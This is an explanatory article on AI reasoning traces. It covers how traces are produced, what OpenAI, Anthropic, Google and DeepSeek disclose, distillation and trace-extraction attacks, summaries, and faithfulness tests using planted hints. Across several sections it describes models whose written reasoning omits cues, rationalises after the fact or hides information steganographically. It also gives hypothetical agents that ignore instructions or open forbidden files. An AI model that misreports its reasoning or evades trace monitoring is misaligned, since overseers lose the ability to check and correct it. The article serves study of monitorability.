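# What Published Reasoning Traces and Prompts Reveal About AI Models

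## How a model produces a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text an AI language model generates while it works on a task, before its final answer. Developers now train their leading models to write such text at length, and these "reasoning models" account for much of AI's recent progress in mathematics, programming and science. Outsiders seldom see a whole trace. They usually get a shortened version, a summary by another model, or the original prompt, and from this they try to judge how a model found a proof or why an AI agent broke a rule.

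The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that doesn't write a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" at once and then argued, line by line, that a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model went through the lines first, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and answered with the coffee bean. Both responses contain text that looks like reasoning, but only the reasoning model wrote that text before answering, when it could still affect the answer.

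### Tokens and forward passes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Software converts each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which transforms them with arithmetic that depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Part of that arithmetic, called attention, lets the calculation for one token use information from the tokens before it. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

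One trip up the stack is a forward pass. It ends in a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass over the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop like this:

S₀ = the prompt
Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M stands for one forward pass and the choice of a token, and ⊕ stands for appending that token. The loop produces the trace and the answer in the same way, and only a tag in the text separates them.

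### The trace as working memory

A single pass can do only as many steps in sequence as the network has layers. Later passes can reuse stored numbers from earlier passes, but information moves only upward through the layers, so the top layers' results for one token can reach the bottom layers for the next only by becoming part of the text. The new token then enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it.

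Levy and colleagues compare a model writing a reasoning trace to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. That person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else could read. The person would need the board to solve the problem, but it would be a poor record of how they solved it.

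In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from most of the leading AI developers, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) draw a hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism. They argue that because any long enough chain of serial steps in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point, some of the information the model uses for hard tasks has to appear there. They add that people can usually read it because models learn from human language first, though nothing in the mechanism guarantees that.

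Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. To find out whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, a person would go along it and keep count, but *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a shortcut in which one layer handles the digits in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. A string of 1,024 digits then needs ten layers and no written steps. Developers can also add depth. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends tokens through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, quoted by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, put the depth of the company's current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

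### What training rewards

In pre-training, a model learns to continue enormous amounts of human text, which is why its traces mostly read like a person talking through a problem. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards some of the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right.

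The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe for one such model, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule-based program gave points for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags, and for nothing else. Each attempt's reward *r* then became an "advantage" relative to the other attempts at that question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

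Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, but four get the answer right (reward 1) and twelve get it wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable, including both the trace and the answer, and those in the incorrect attempts less probable.

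During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts that nobody had taught it. The scoring program never compared the trace with what the network had computed. An attempt that ended at the right number earned full credit even if it contained a false step or its written steps had no bearing on the answer. Korbak and colleagues liken the trace to the network's internal numbers, because this training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

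R1-Zero's traces also mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This made the traces easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. Rewarding the content of a trace is riskier, since a model may learn to write what the grader favours while computing something else. Developers generally try to avoid this but sometimes fail. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, grading models had access to the traces in some of OpenAI's training, and Anthropic exposed traces in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

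Training a model on answers does not always make it depend on its trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each trace off at successive points and measured how probable the model's final answer was at each one. If it was about as probable near the start as at the end, the trace had contributed little. On 19 of the 40 tasks the trace mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it hardly mattered after training. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the trace alone, and on 17 tasks this became harder after training. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

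These were small models solving short puzzles, many of which a model could learn to solve without writing anything, so the figures do not carry over to a leading model working on a research problem. But they fit the working-memory argument. A model relies on its trace when the task requires it, and rewarding right answers does not by itself create that need.

### Prompts, scaffolds and runs

The loop starts from a prompt, which can mean a task prompt or a system prompt. The task prompt contains the instructions and problem for one piece of work. The system prompt contains standing instructions, for instance about tone or forbidden topics, that a developer places before every conversation in a product. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, so a published task prompt may be only part of the text that shaped the trace.

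Much current work also involves a scaffold, the software around a model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as mediating between the model and its environment and structuring the model's planning. A scaffold may run the model repeatedly, give it tools such as a web browser, or coordinate several copies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares several arrangements. The simplest is a single call to the model, with a fixed system prompt and the test question as the user's message. In another, one copy of the model drafts a response and a second copy, with a different system prompt, criticises it. A test's system prompt and the scaffold can interfere with each other. A restrictive system prompt from the test stopped one scaffold from functioning in all ten cases the researchers tried with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

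A run is one complete attempt at a task, by a model alone or by a scaffold. A scaffolded run can contain many traces. Because the model chooses tokens partly by chance, two runs from the same prompt can produce different traces and answers.

### A small example

One school problem is to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. Solving it takes two multiplications. The wording in the table is illustrative.

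| Part | Text | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Explain school mathematics briefly and clearly. | The developer, and the public if the developer publishes it |
| Task prompt | James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. How many metres is that per week? | The person who wrote it |
| Raw trace | Three sprints, three times, so 3 × 3 = 9 sprints. Wait, is 60 the distance for one sprint or for all three? For one. So 9 × 60 = 540. | The developer, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights |
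| Reasoning summary | Worked out the number of sprints per week and multiplied it by the distance. | The user, in many products |
| Answer | James runs 540 metres a week. | The user |

The raw trace is the text exactly as the model generated it. DeepSeek released R1 for download, so anyone with the hardware to run it can read its traces in full. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI's programming interface returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, while Anthropic's could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and the default depended on the model. OpenAI had withheld raw traces from users since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

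### Four links

The network's computation produces a raw trace, the raw trace becomes the published text, and the reader draws a conclusion from that text. Information can be lost or changed at each step.

The network may arrive at 540 during its first pass over the prompt, because its training data contained many similar problems, and then generate two multiplications that give that answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model reconstructs its written reasoning from an answer it already has.

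**From raw trace to published text.** The summary in the table leaves out the doubt about the 60 metres. This omission is harmless here, but summarizing a trace of many pages in the same way could remove a failed approach or a lucky guess.

**From published text to conclusion.** A reader can misjudge even an exact copy of a raw trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people real traces for simple problems, including the one about James. In each of 50 questions, they marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on to produce it. They had found the right answer by removing the earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the marked sentence again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the James trace, the marked sentence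 stated that each sprint is 60 metres. The model had depended on a filler remark about breaking the problem down step by step, rather than on the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that gives the same distance.

That result is striking, but the test was narrow. The distance was also in the prompt, so the model could still get it from there after the researchers deleted it from the trace. Participants misjudged which sentence influenced the wording of the next, but a reader could make that mistake and still correctly see that the model multiplied nine by 60.

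### Faithful, legible, complete, correct

Readers easily confuse four qualities of a trace. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. It is legible if a person can follow it easily, complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the result, and correct if its steps are valid and its answer is right. Researchers have begun to measure some of these separately. Davies and Bearman propose a legibility score from 0 to 4 that does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct or faithful, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility apart from "coverage", which is close to completeness.

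Levy and colleagues' *State over Tokens* separates the four with an example. The Catalan numbers are a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose a program computes them one at a time and writes down each result: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Every number is correct and legible, and the program needed the earlier ones to reach 42. But the list is far from complete. It omits the work behind the last term (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42), and a different method could have produced the same list. If the program instead adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten from everything it reads, it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still reports 42 as its answer. The notes work as well as before, but a reader who takes them literally will think the arithmetic is wrong.

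Whether an answer is correct doesn't settle whether its trace is faithful. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how anyone found it, so a correct proof can come with a trace that misreports how the model found it. And if a model adds three and three where it should multiply, writes down six sprints, and uses that six to get 360 metres, its trace is faithful even though its answer is wrong.

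## What developers publish, what they withhold, and why

Anyone who studies a leading model's reasoning from outside depends on the text its developer releases. The developer may release the raw trace, a summary written by another model, a trace with parts cut, a single quoted line or nothing, and this choice affects what a reader can check.

### Kinds of disclosure

DeepSeek-R1 and later open-weight (downloadable) models provide the fullest disclosure, the raw trace, to anyone who runs them. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users worked out that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also provides its full reasoning text, while the models OpenAI hosts provide summaries. Someone with the weights can run the same prompt repeatedly to see which steps recur, or delete part of a trace to see whether the answer changes. But they can't tell from reading a trace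 whether it accurately describes what the network computed.

When a company hides a model's reasoning trace and shows only a summary, users can check whether the summary makes sense and fits the answer, but they can't compare it with the trace.

Developers sometimes publish an abridged trace, a cut or rewritten version of one raw trace, alongside a result. One accompanies an AI-found result on the unit distance problem in geometry. A mathematician can check the arguments in such a trace and learn some of the ideas the model tried, but can't tell from the text alone what was cut or how many other runs failed.

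Safety reports often quote a sentence or two of a model's output, such as a statement that it may be in a test. An exact quotation proves that the model generated those words once. Readers need counts to know whether it does so often, and the surrounding lines to know what the words meant.

A developer can also let chosen outsiders read raw traces in confidence. These evaluators can look for examples that contradict the developer's account, which people who read only published quotations can't do. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators, who see only the traces the developer chooses to show them. Customers have sometimes been able to ask for similar access. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* directed the few customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models to the company's sales team.

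### From o1 to the end of 2026

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, included sample traces for several hard problems, but the product hid the raw traces and gave users a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it hid them because of user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor traces. It accepted that this had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Developers who paid for o1 through the API didn't get even the summary, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025).

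DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed every user the whole trace. The Social Science Research Council found that the feature was very popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow. In February, OpenAI gave users of its o3-mini model a fuller display, though still not the raw trace. An OpenAI representative said that a processing step simplified complicated passages, removed unsafe ones and translated the text into the user's language, according to *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025). These changes make the display easier to use but move it further from what the model wrote.

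Anthropic, by contrast, began by showing raw traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also released in February 2025. With Claude 4 that May, it switched to summaries written by a smaller model, though it said only about 5% of traces were long enough to need one. In June, the Social Science Research Council still ranked Anthropic's policy as the most open because it showed full reasoning, but that description was already out of date for the new models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text by default, and customers had to request a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

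Google's Gemini also used to show its traces, and some prominent early research on reasoning used them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google quickly switched to hiding the traces, probably for fear that competitors would train on them.

At the end of 2026 none of the three companies shows the raw traces of its leading hosted models:

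- OpenAI still offers summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, which according to the developer documentation of OpenAI can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands.
- Anthropic offers summaries, but its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, leave the field for them empty by default. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation as it stood in late November, lists no setting that returns the raw trace. *Beyond Training* had still counted full text among Anthropic's options in May.
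- Google conceals Gemini's reasoning as well, according to research that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in September (Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*).

Even a customer who asks for a summary may not get one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply on the company's behalf called missing summaries from o3 "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request gave the model tools. By then, OpenAI had improved the summaries of its GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3. Agents use tools, so o3's summaries were least dependable in agentic work, where customers might most want to review the reasoning. Customers also had to verify their organisation to receive summaries. The level of detail varies too. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in *'concise' reasoning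 summary returns null since March 27*, describes different summarisers for different models. A short or missing summary may therefore reflect a setting or a fault, and doesn't show that the model reasoned little.

### Protection against distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or traces of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. They object when competitors distil their models without permission, and they now stress this more than any other reason for hiding traces.

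*Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the leading American developers, argues that traces are a prime target for distillation because they reflect how a model gets to its answer. An answer to a hard problem gives a student model only the result to imitate, while the trace also gives it intermediate steps, checks and corrections. The student can pick up the teacher's capabilities without its safety training. If the teacher can find weaknesses in software but usually refuses to attack strangers' computers, the student may learn to find the weaknesses without learning to refuse.

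In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That figure counts exchanges of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the three companies gained from Claude's reasoning in particular. In June the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) listed unauthorised distillation as one of three ways for rivals to catch up, along with industrial espionage and getting more computing power.

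In October, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports internal tests of attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers. These succeeded 54.0% of the time against the safeguards GPT-6 Astra launched with, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), points out that these are OpenAI's own measurements and that both the model and the safeguards differ between the two figures.

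Such figures show how well the companies guard their traces. The value of guarding them depends on how much a trace adds to what a competitor can already get from answers, summaries and open-weight models that anyone may train on.

Lambert is sceptical of much of the alarm about distillation, which he says in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* is standard across the industry. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert objects mostly to the word and to the proposed laws. He would call what the Chinese laboratories did jailbreaking or abuse of an interface, and he worries that laws against "distillation" would restrict the open models that academics and small companies depend on. He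 also passes on a more speculative argument from the writer Kevin Xu that laboratories which rely on copying never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off might make them stronger competitors in the long run. Lambert doesn't want companies to open their traces, and thinks they should be able to sell access to a model without giving away what they meant to keep.

Developers can also rewrite a trace before releasing it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to do this so that the trace is less useful for training or carries a watermark. For a reader who wants to know how the model worked, this could be worse than an open refusal, because a rewritten trace, unlike a summary, could pass for the original.

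### What OpenAI's student models learned

The best public evidence that exact traces are worth protecting is an experiment in OpenAI's November report. A teacher model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that a user would see and the other on the exact traces. It tested both students before and after a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

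One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The other was SEC-bench Pro, also a test of cybersecurity skill. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
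| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces performed best in every row. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits how much capability is transferred.

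The size of the advantage is less clear. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that performance came from the starting model and the reinforcement learning rather than the summaries, but a competitor who gets only summaries can apparently still build a student that comes fairly close. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the two students from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but widened it from 6.4 points to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

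The order even reversed when the students had a smaller reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the other scored 13.6%. One plausible explanation is that a student trained on long traces learns to write long ones and runs out of tokens before it finishes. The experiment used one starting model and one training recipe, and OpenAI says it is continuing with others.

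It is tempting to read these scores as a measure of how much explanation a summary loses, as if the summaries kept 73% of the story. But OpenAI scored what the students could do afterwards. It didn't ask anybody to work out from either text why the teacher had done something. A text can be good for one purpose and bad for the other:

- Suppose a trace contains 3,000 lines of routine checking, and a summary replaces them with "checked each function for memory errors." An auditor may have lost almost nothing. A student has lost 3,000 lines of practice material.
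- Suppose instead that the teacher got its answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open, and that the trace mentions this in one sentence. If the summary drops the sentence, the student's score on a security test will hardly change, but the auditor has lost the fact that mattered most.

A student model could also learn from a trace that inaccurately describes the teacher's computation. If it were trained on the notes in Levy and colleagues' example, where ten is added to every number, it might learn to add ten to the numbers in its own notes. So the comparison supports the claim that exact traces are useful to competitors, but it doesn't show how much those traces explain about the teacher's computation.

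### The commercial reason

In 2024, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason for withholding reasoning traces. A few months later Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, said more bluntly, in a comment Jackson quotes, that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation." He added that experienced users wanted to see the traces and that OpenAI would look for a balance. OpenAI gave o3-mini a fuller reasoning display a few weeks after R1 appeared, which suggests that the balance depends partly on what competitors offer.

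This commercial motive is hard to separate from concern about safety, since both lead a company to hide the same text. OpenAI's rules that took effect on 20 November 2026 are some evidence that the commercial motive matters a good deal. According to 日本時事新聞, they forbid customers to use OpenAI's models or their outputs to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban applies however safe the new model would be, and a rule meant only to prevent unsafe copies could be much narrower.

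The safety argument could still be right, because a copied model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the company warning about it stands to lose money. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to make the argument even if it were wrong, and nearly all the figures supporting it come from them.

### Private and hazardous content

Traces can contain things that shouldn't be public. Outsiders have extracted hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 315,320 blocks of this reasoning that developers had posted publicly without knowing what they contained, researchers quoted by Schneier found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, a category that includes passwords and access keys. They also found hazardous information in the reasoning behind some refusals of harmful requests.

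The private items are rare, about one for every 570 blocks, though a single working credential can do a lot of damage. It isn't clear that hiding the reasoning protected anyone, because the developers who posted these blocks couldn't read them and so couldn't find and delete a password first. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that private information in encrypted reasoning isn't visible to someone inspecting a transcript. On some of its newest models, Anthropic now ties the reasoning to the account that produced it, so a shared or leaked transcript is less likely to expose that reasoning.

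Hazardous content is a better reason to withhold traces. If someone asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a model might work through the technical details in its trace before refusing, and publishing the trace would reveal those details anyway. This justifies filtering certain passages rather than withholding every trace, since most traces are about things like spreadsheets and broken code. But a filter would often remove the passages that safety researchers most need to read. Giving evaluators confidential access to the full traces handles this problem better than public display could.

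### Traces that nobody trains to look good

One reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for hiding traces was that it helps keep them an honest record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor traces for signs that a model was, say, manipulating a user. That only works if the model can write freely, so OpenAI said it couldn't train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. But a trace without such training may contain offensive or alarming text, so OpenAI decided not to show it to users.

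This worry is reasonable, because a company that displays traces to millions of people will get complaints about them and will be tempted to train the model to write traces that draw fewer complaints. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 was a mild intervention, but it shows that a company with visible traces may train them to be more readable.

Traces hidden from users can still affect training. Redwood Research described how OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally graded traces, and those incidents had nothing to do with the companies' customers. A company can also keep its traces out of training without hiding everything. It can commit not to train on their content, let evaluators verify that commitment, and show users a summary.

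The argument for withholding raw traces also applies only to readers whose complaints might lead a company to clean them up. Auditors who have asked for raw traces are unlikely to complain about untidiness.

### Users who pay for text they can't read

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer sees them. If a model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer pays for 20,500 tokens and can read 500, plus a summary if there is one. Anthropic warns that the number of tokens billed won't match the text in the response. OpenAI warns that a request can reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer still pays but may get no visible answer.

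O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to keep track of what their agents are doing. The point about payment isn't very strong by itself. Customers are arguably buying the answer, and a company could charge more per answer to cover the reasoning without showing any more text. But customers who are billed for tokens they can't see have to trust the company's count.

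The point about agents is better. O'Shei grants that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Suppose an agent is told to tidy a database and is about to delete the wrong table. A log of its actions will show the deletion once it has happened, but the trace might show that the agent had misread or decided to ignore the instruction a few minutes earlier, in time to stop it. O'Shei gives no figures for how often this happens, and the companies can monitor traces themselves. But a company watching for serious misconduct across millions of conversations may not know which table a particular customer wanted to keep.

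Anthropic is testing a partial substitute in which a model gives short progress updates between tool uses. In the documentation's example, the model reports that it has confirmed a fault in how a program renews an expired token and is about to edit a file to fix it. Such updates would help someone following the work notice a mistake, but they wouldn't necessarily show what else the model had considered.

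Customers who want more than this can't always get it by asking the model. Several of Anthropic's models may refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer and classify it as attempted extraction, though an honest auditor can send much the same request as someone trying to distill the model.

The defences also hinder some ordinary work. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict what developers who want the model to keep its stored reasoning can change earlier in a conversation. Developers have good reasons to make these changes, such as shortening a long history. If the stored reasoning is lost, the model may have to think again, which takes more tokens and time, and its answers can get worse. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic puts the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks at under 0.1%, and charges for blocked requests too. OpenAI's report gave no such rate.

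The Social Science Research Council proposed tiered access as a compromise in 2025. Businesses that use AI in critical work could get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get records they could audit. This answers O'Shei without opening traces to everyone. The weak point is the access for businesses, because distillers already work through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and some would presumably apply as businesses doing critical work. AI companies would have to check their customers much more carefully, which is easier when the customer is a hospital with a contract than an individual programmer paying by credit card.

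### What a summary leaves out

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never sees the result, so it has no opportunity to correct a mistake. Anthropic's documentation illustrates the format with a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm and gives three divisions:

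1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 21, which is the answer. The mathematics is complete and anyone can check it, but these lines could summarise many different traces. The model might have written exactly these lines. It might also have made an error in the second division and gone back, tried factorising both numbers first, or written down 21 straight away and used the algorithm to confirm it. A good summariser could produce the same three lines from each of these traces, because they are the key idea in every case.

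This is harmless for a divisor, but with a proof or an agent's decision, the omitted parts may be what a reader is looking for. A summary can leave out failed approaches and how long the model spent on them. It can also make a successful guess look planned, or omit a doubt the model never resolved. The exact wording is usually lost too, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a model wrote that it "must" or "could" break a rule. The processing OpenAI described for o3-mini deliberately removed unsafe passages.

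Some summaries are also uneven. Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the output are more detailed than the rest. Readers of those summaries therefore see much more of how the model started than of how it finished, and could miss a later change of plan.

There is little direct evidence on how often summaries leave out something important. The Social Science Research Council wrote in June 2025 that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries were to the full trace. OpenAI's experiment with student models had both summaries and full traces of the same work, which are needed to study this, but it measured something else.

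A direct test would be simple. Researchers would take a sample of raw traces and mark what a reader might want to know, such as abandoned approaches, unresolved doubts, use of a hint, or a stated intention to break a rule. They would then count how many of these appeared in the summaries, and how many statements in the summaries had no basis in the traces. The developers could run this test on their own products now, and so could evaluators with confidential access. Anyone else could try it with an open-weight model and their own summariser, but the result would be only a rough guide to the summarisers that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

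Until someone publishes figures like these, a summary is better evidence of what a trace contains than of what it lacks. If a summary mentions that the model tried a proof by induction, the trace probably contains that attempt, unless the summariser made it up. But the trace may also contain dozens of failed attempts that the summary doesn't mention.

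## Whether the written steps report what produced the answer

Even with the full raw trace, a reader can't tell whether it reports what produced the answer. Since 2023, researchers have studied this mainly by adding to a prompt something likely to change the model's answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it.

### Two demands

A faithful trace mentions whatever influenced the answer and doesn't give as a reason anything that played no part. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and its trace discusses only her income. The trace is incomplete even if her income also counted against her, because it leaves out the postcode. If her income made no difference, the trace also gives a false reason.

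Omissions and false reasons call for different tests. To find an omission, a researcher changes something in the prompt, sees whether the answer changes, and looks for that thing in the trace. To find a false reason, the researcher has to remove the stated reason, often by editing the trace, and see whether the answer stays the same. Most published figures on faithfulness come from tests for omissions.

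Davies and Bearman list three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The first is the post-hoc rationalisation described earlier. In the second, the network needs the extra passes that come with writing a trace, but the words don't describe what it computes during them. In the third, called steganography, the wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see, for instance in the choice between two synonyms. Planted cues can expose rationalisation. Researchers look for the second fault by editing or cutting the trace, and for steganography by rewording the trace and checking whether the model then does worse. A model could therefore do well on tests with planted cues and still have either of the other faults.

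### How a hint test works

The planted cue, which researchers also call a hint or a clue, points to a particular answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the one the cue pointed to.
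4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, each with and without the cue. With the cue, 40 answers change to the cued option, and the traces for 10 of those answers mention the cue. The faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because their answers show no sign that the cue influenced them.

Some of the 40 answers may have moved by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Anthropic's researchers correct for this by assuming that a chance move is equally likely to land on any other option. If each question has four options and 6 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the cued one, then chance moves about 3 answers to each option. About 3 of the 40 moves to the cued option were therefore probably chance too:

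corrected score = 10 / (40 − 6/2) = 10/37 ≈ 27%

The non-profit evaluator METR criticised this correction in August 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model that has ruled out two of the options guesses only among the rest, and it may solve the problem on the second try. METR put 198 hard science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, with no cue either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those (about 31%) correctly the second time. If a cue had pointed to the right answers, the test would have wrongly attributed those 16 changes to the cue and counted the traces as unfaithful for not mentioning it. This is much less of a problem when the cue points to a wrong answer.

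The test also excludes cases where the cue leaves the answer unchanged. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, these make up 67 to 76% of cases, and many models fail to mention the cue in them too. It is debatable whether this omission is unfaithful. If the model ignored the professor's opinion, leaving it out misreports nothing, but if the model considered the opinion and rejected it, the trace omits part of the reasoning.

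### From Turpin to the 2026 measurements

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they gave models reasoning puzzles with a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features systematically changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the model simply read the question, reasoned in writing and answered from that reasoning, the biasing feature could affect the answer only through the text. Since the feature changed the answers without appearing in the text, that account must be wrong.

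In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models of the current kind, which Turpin's models were not. They added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. When a cue changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader couldn't take length as a sign that a trace was faithful.

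Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models in 2026, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size didn't predict the rate well. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

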